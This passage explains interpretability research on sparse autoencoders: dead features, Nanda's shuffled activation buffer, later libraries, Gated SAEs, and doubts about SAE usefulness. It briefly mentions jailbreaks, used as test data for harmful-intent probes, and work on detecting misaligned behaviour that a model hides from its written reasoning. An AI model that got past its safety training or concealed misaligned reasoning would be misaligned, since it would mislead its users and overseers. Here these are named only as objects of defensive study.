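Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan addressed Nanda's puzzle in Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes. They believed they had identified the shared direction. The rare features had almost all their encoder weight on a small number of neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Almost all the other features had similar weights on the same neurons, but the frequently active ones also had substantial weights elsewhere.

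Their explanation, like the commenter's, starts from features that never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a feature activates, training pushes it down, and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero. The remaining weights come from the way the SAE centres its input, which makes a feature's value before the ReLU z = w · (x − b_d) + b_e. For a weakly active neuron, x − b_d is nonzero and nearly the same on every token. A weight of the opposite sign on that neuron therefore lowers z by about the same amount every time, just as a more negative offset b_e would. For instance, if thirty neurons each have a value of about −0.1 after the subtraction, a weight of 2 on each lowers z by about 6 on every token.

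This also suggests why the features end up alike. Each time training lowers z, it changes the weight on a neuron in proportion to that neuron's value of x − b_d. These changes accumulate if the value is constant, whereas many of them cancel out if it keeps changing sign. The constant values are the same for every feature in the SAE.

This account could explain the missing negative offsets, although the note does not discuss them. If the weights on these neurons already act as a negative offset, b_e need not be especially low. A comparison between features should use b_e plus the average of w · (x − b_d), but the commenter reported only b_e. Still, Templeton and colleagues say that training lowers b_e as well as changing the weights, so one would expect b_e to be somewhat lower for these features. It remains unclear why this was visible in Anthropic's SAE and not in Nanda's.

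The direction that appeared after Nanda excluded the first is harder to explain with Anthropic's account. If the first direction were exactly opposite to the list of constant values, the constants would add nothing to z for any direction at right angles to it. They could still lower z if the match were only approximate. With constants of −0.1 and −0.2 on two neurons and a forbidden direction of (1, 1), for example, weights of −1 and 1 lower z by 0.1. The new SAE also learned its own b_d, which could have changed the constants. Anthropic's account could explain the result in either case, but the commenter's more general version explains it without extra assumptions.

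Nanda's failed searches are partly consistent with Anthropic's account. The layer's average activation depends heavily on its strongly active neurons, so a direction built from weakly active ones could easily look unrelated to it. His finding that the direction was not concentrated in a few neurons is harder to reconcile with "a small number" of neurons, unless that number is in the dozens or more. Anthropic confirmed some implications of the account on larger models, but not on GELU-1L. It asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

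More recent work supports the general idea that a constant part of the input can silence features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. They split a feature's value before the ReLU into a constant part, which comes from the average activation μ, and a part that varies with the input. When μ is large compared with the variation, features that point away from it are dead before training begins. For SAEs with a ReLU, the predicted share is

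P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

where γ is the length of μ divided by that of the vector of standard deviations, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 almost no features start out dead, while at γ = 15 about 39% do. The rank correlation between γ and the measured share was 0.82. Nanda's features did not start out dead, so this is a related mechanism and not a test of Anthropic's explanation.

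### How far ordinary features recur

Nanda compared the average direction of the rare features across seeds, but he did not report how many of the ordinary features reappeared. Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the kind Nanda used, were more stable than those with TopK, a newer rule that keeps only the k largest activations on each token. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

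The features that fail to recur seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. Groups of unstable features still covered the same low-dimensional subspaces of the activation space from run to run, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided those subspaces up differently. In artificial data with known features, SAEs could also recover such a subspace without recovering the individual features inside it.

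This looks like the reverse of Nanda's result, in which the least useful features agreed almost perfectly. The difference is probably because he averaged the encoder directions of thousands of features, which hides how they differ individually, and did not compare their decoder directions. A method that pairs features one to one and requires both directions to match, as several later studies do, would probably find few matches in a cluster with scattered decoders.

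Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Nanda's 92% is therefore weak evidence of how many of his ordinary features another run would have found.

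### Preventing dead features

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the shared direction was a side effect, and that the underlying problem was the L1 penalty killing features before they learned a useful direction. Anthropic's first remedy, resampling, gives dead features new weights aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. A later remedy, ghost gradients, trains dead features through a separate reconstruction that uses only those features. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* listed ghost gradients among its most useful methods in early 2024. But Anthropic saw a big improvement on one-layer models and little difference on larger ones. It also found a bug that had applied the method to every feature at the start of training, and fixing it made the results worse.

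Newer recipes rely more on initialization and the sparsity rule. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaced the L1 penalty with TopK and added a loss term, AuxK, that trains dead features to reconstruct the error the other features leave. Few features died even in its largest SAEs. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) starts the encoder as a copy of the decoder and lets them diverge during training. It also sets the offsets so that every feature activates at first.

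Simon and colleagues found that when γ was high, AuxK left at least 75% of features dead in the worst cases, because the SAE's bias takes too long to learn the average activation. Subtracting the average beforehand cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Language models were easier, and the researchers could train an SAE without dead features on every one they tried.

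Nanda's SAE had no dead features, so a low count of them does not rule out a problem like his. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) addresses features that are rarely active but not yet dead. A rarely active feature gets fewer updates, which makes it less useful and so even rarer. The paper labels a feature as dying if it is among the least active quarter and activates less than 60% as often as predicted by a curve fitted to all the features. It then trains these features on the remaining reconstruction error, as AuxK does for dead ones, and reports fewer dying and dead features.

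## How the code and weights were used

### What Nanda released

Readers of "Towards Monosemanticity" could browse Anthropic's features on the web, but they could not run new text through the SAE or calculate a statistic that the paper had left out. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* let them do both with SAEs of the same kind, providing two trained SAEs and a tutorial on Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. Without having to train anything, one commenter on Nanda's post plotted the offsets of the rare features to test an explanation for them, and another measured how much the decoder directions overlapped.

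Nanda published his code and some practical advice for people who wanted to train an SAE themselves. He found it useful to track the SAE's loss, the language model's loss with the reconstruction in place, and how often each feature activated. Activation frequencies show early on if λ is badly chosen.

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom estimated that 20 hours of training on the type of graphics card Nanda used might cost about $10. At that rate, Nanda's 12 hours of training would have cost around $6.

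### The activation buffer

Other researchers credited Nanda's method of supplying the SAE with training data more than any other part of his code. Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, gives figures of about 8,000 bytes per token for activations and 2 for text. GELU-1L has 2,048 neurons, so at two bytes per number the activations for 2 billion tokens would fill about 8 terabytes, which was more space than Nanda had.

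He also couldn't simply generate activations in order and train on them as they came. Tokens from the same prompt have related activations, and Anthropic's researchers had advised him to keep them out of the same training batch as far as possible. His solution was a buffer that holds a small part of the data at a time:

1. Run the language model on many prompts and store the activation vectors.
2. Shuffle the stored vectors.
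3. Train the SAE on batches of 4,096 vectors from the shuffled store.
4. When half the vectors are used up, replace them with activations from new prompts, shuffle everything again and go back to step 3.

The post gives the buffer's size as 1.5 million prompts of 128 tokens each. This is probably a slip for 1.5 million tokens, since 1.5 million prompts would take up nearly 800 gigabytes, compared with about 6 for the tokens. A buffer of 1.5 million tokens holds about 12,000 prompts, so in a random batch of 4,096 tokens, about 70% would come from a prompt with no other token in the batch. Without shuffling, each batch would consist of 32 whole prompts. Even with shuffling, tokens from the same prompt end up in nearby batches, which Nanda thought "may still be bad".

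Nanda might have managed with less data. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on a fixed number of tokens but varied how many of the activations were unique, repeating them to make up the total. For SAEs with about 16,000 features, trained on 1.28 billion tokens, 20 million unique activations were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. If that held for GELU-1L, Nanda could have stored about 80 gigabytes of activations on an ordinary disk and trained on them repeatedly. But the paper's SAEs used a newer sparsity rule on the residual stream of a much larger model, so the number his needed could be quite different.

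### SAEs for Pythia and GPT-2

In December 2023, Marks and Mueller released SAEs for every MLP layer of Pythia-70m, a six-layer open model, in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They wanted SAEs for another project and had found none they could use. Like Nanda, they lacked the space to store all their activations, so they kept a buffer "following Neel Nanda's replication". They took most of the rest of their method from Anthropic's paper, including the more elaborate resampling and the decoder directions of length 1, so they did not inherit Nanda's decoder bug.

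Marks and Mueller's results also show that little of a training recipe carries over from one model to another. One of their two sets of SAEs used Nanda's λ of 0.003, but only 12–23% of its features stayed alive. In the other set, which used a lower λ, some layers had more than 170 features active per token. Marks and Mueller called the SAEs "decent, but not amazing" and replaced them with better ones two months later.

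Bloom's SAEs followed in February 2024. He trained one for each of 12 points along the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which interpretability researchers had already studied extensively. Each SAE had about 25,000 features. Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored the project through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Bloom used a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, which he refilled when it was half empty, and called this "Neel's approach".

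Bloom's main improvements cut training from 20 hours to 3. He attributed them to ghost gradients, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start (warm-up), and a better starting value for b_d, rather than to the buffer. Someone then pointed out a bug in his ghost gradients, and after further tests he concluded that some of the drop in dead features had come from training smaller SAEs.

Other people could check this work because the weights were public. One commenter recalculated Bloom's statistics and noticed that he had measured variance without subtracting the mean. Bloom agreed, corrected the calculation and got very similar figures. They also disagreed about how much the SAEs damaged the model's predictions, and Bloom loaded one of the commenter's SAEs to look for the cause.

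Bloom's code, first shared as *MATS SAE Training*, became SAELens, an open library for training and loading SAEs. Bloom and Chanin's *SAELens Training* uses the same GPT-2 SAEs as its loading example and repeats passages from the *MATS SAE Training* instructions. The older version already had an "activation store" that shuffled activations from many prompts, and its default settings work out to 524,288 tokens. This code is the clearest route by which Nanda's buffer reached people who may never have read his post.

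### Conmy's tests of the recipe

Nanda changed several parts of Anthropic's method at once, so his results could not show which changes mattered. Conmy varied some of them on GELU-1L itself. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, he ranked the number of features as most important, followed by resampling, learning-rate warm-up, learning rate and then shuffling.

Conmy tested Nanda's shortcut of giving rare features new random weights against a version of Anthropic's resampling, using several SAEs with 131,000 features. The shortcut made the SAEs slightly sparser but greatly reduced the loss recovered.

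Conmy had copied the idea of a shuffled buffer from Nanda, but three SAEs trained without shuffling matched or beat his best shuffled runs on the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. This greatly surprised him, because he had expected training to get much worse without shuffling. He did not recommend that anyone stop shuffling.

Conmy acknowledged the limits of these tests. He wrote the post quickly, about a month after the experiments, and had stopped many runs early. Most SAEs were trained on only about 245 million tokens, an eighth of what Nanda used. Conmy judged them only by L0 and loss recovered, so he could have missed changes that made features harder to interpret. The documents were already in random order, so even the unshuffled runs used a mixture of documents.

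Prompt length may explain the shuffling result. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that shuffling did matter for Pythia-2.8B when they used sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that length, an unshuffled batch of 4,096 tokens comes from two documents, compared with 32 at Conmy's length of 128. The model also differed, so this explanation is only plausible, but anyone training on long documents has good reason to keep the buffer.

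### Training on the MLP layer's output

Nanda thought of his main suggestion for improving the method only after he had trained his SAEs. It addressed the wasted work of reconstructing the three quarters of activation dimensions that cannot affect the model's output. GELU-1L computes that output, a list of 512 numbers, by multiplying the 2,048 neuron activations by a matrix, W_out. For instance, if two neurons have exactly opposite output weights, raising both activations by the same amount changes nothing later in the model, but the change still counts toward the SAE's squared error.

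Nanda measured how much of each feature's encoder and decoder lay in these irrelevant dimensions. For random directions, the share would average 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The actual shares varied much more, so the features were not oriented randomly relative to W_out. However, a significant part of each feature still represented something the model could not use.

He proposed training SAEs on the 512-number output instead. For the same number of features, the SAE would be a quarter of the size and need a quarter of the compute to run. He guessed that the features would stay much the same. However, the SAE would no longer have a weight for each neuron, so the number of neurons a feature uses could not be measured in the same way.

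Many later SAEs used the MLP layer's output. Marks and Mueller trained SAEs on it, as did Rajamanoharan and colleagues for their larger models, but neither group credits Nanda with the idea. Anyone working with a model of several layers could have arrived at it independently, because the output is the only part of the MLP layer that reaches later layers.

### GELU-1L at Google DeepMind

By 2024 Nanda was at Google DeepMind, where GELU-1L became a cheap test model for new kinds of SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it to develop the Gated SAE, which corrects a side effect of the L1 penalty called shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a decoder direction of length 1 and a true strength of a. If no other feature is active, the SAE chooses the activation f that minimises

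(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the penalty makes the SAE underestimate the feature's activation even when it detects the feature correctly.

A Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder, the gate, to decide whether each feature is active and another part to estimate how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate's on/off decision provides no gradient for training, the loss also includes the error from reconstructing the input using the gate's values before that decision and a frozen copy of the decoder.

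Gated SAEs needed half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for the same loss recovered at many of the sites tested in larger models. The experiments on GELU-1L helped to explain why. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE and corrected only the sizes of its activations, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the performance gap remained, so Gated SAEs seem to learn better directions as well. In a blinded comparison of 342 features, those from Gated SAEs were rated an average of 0.13 higher for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

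Training an SAE took about 7 hours on GELU-1L and up to 47 on Gemma-7B, so the small model was practical for this sort of test. The paper cites Nanda's post for its shuffled buffer, but the new design was mainly Rajamanoharan's. Nanda and Rohin Shah edited the manuscript and "provided leadership and advice".

In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. That August, the team released *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The team shuffled activations in groups of about a million, though by then it could save them in advance.

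### What would have happened anyway

Four projects credit Nanda's buffer: those by Marks and Mueller, Conmy, Bloom, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Only Marks and Mueller had no obvious working relationship with him. *Llama Scope* describes the same procedure, including refilling at the halfway point, but doesn't say where it came from. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shuffles a buffer of a million tokens to avoid storing everything. The researchers might have taken the method from existing code or worked it out themselves, since programmers already used similar buffers to shuffle large datasets.

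SAE research would almost certainly have grown even without the replication. Anthropic had explained its method in detail, and Cunningham and colleagues had published their code, which Marks and Mueller pointed their readers to. The AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder*, a separate open library, follows Anthropic's approach by default. Nanda's release probably saved early users some weeks of work, but it's hard to name a later result that depended on it.

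Nanda's other contributions may have mattered more than the replication. Both the AI Safety Foundation's library and Bloom's code get their activations through TransformerLens, which Nanda created before the replication. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he mentored. This is one person's impression, but Bloom's project is consistent with it.

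### Nanda's later doubts about SAEs

In 2025 Nanda's team, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, reported that SAEs had failed a practical test: detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations using labelled examples. They expected the probe to do well on familiar data but hoped that a few SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of request.

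The training set had 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUROC (the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one) of 0.999. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 features fitted it well but generalised less well than the probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did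 worse on the new data, so some of the information was missing from the SAEs altogether.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, a question-mark feature separated harmful from harmless requests because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues fixed the data, which also made the linear probe more reliable, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. However, they thought they could have found the problem by other means.

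One task is limited evidence, and Smith and colleagues weren't sure that even a perfect SAE should outperform other methods on it. But other attempts were also disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels, Nanda and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour SAEs and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

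Nanda's team gave basic SAE research lower priority. It said that SAEs were still useful for exploring unexplained behaviour but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems that bear directly on AI safety in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

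SAE research continued after the team became less enthusiastic about it. Bloom, Tigges and colleagues have since added tutorials to *SAELens* (2024) on training SAEs with artificial data, where researchers know the true features in advance. With such data, researchers can detect when an SAE reconstructs its inputs well but misses the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

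Nanda has not joined the researchers who have gone back to studying neurons. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without training a second model to untangle them. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda thinks this uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more effort into work that could improve AI safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.
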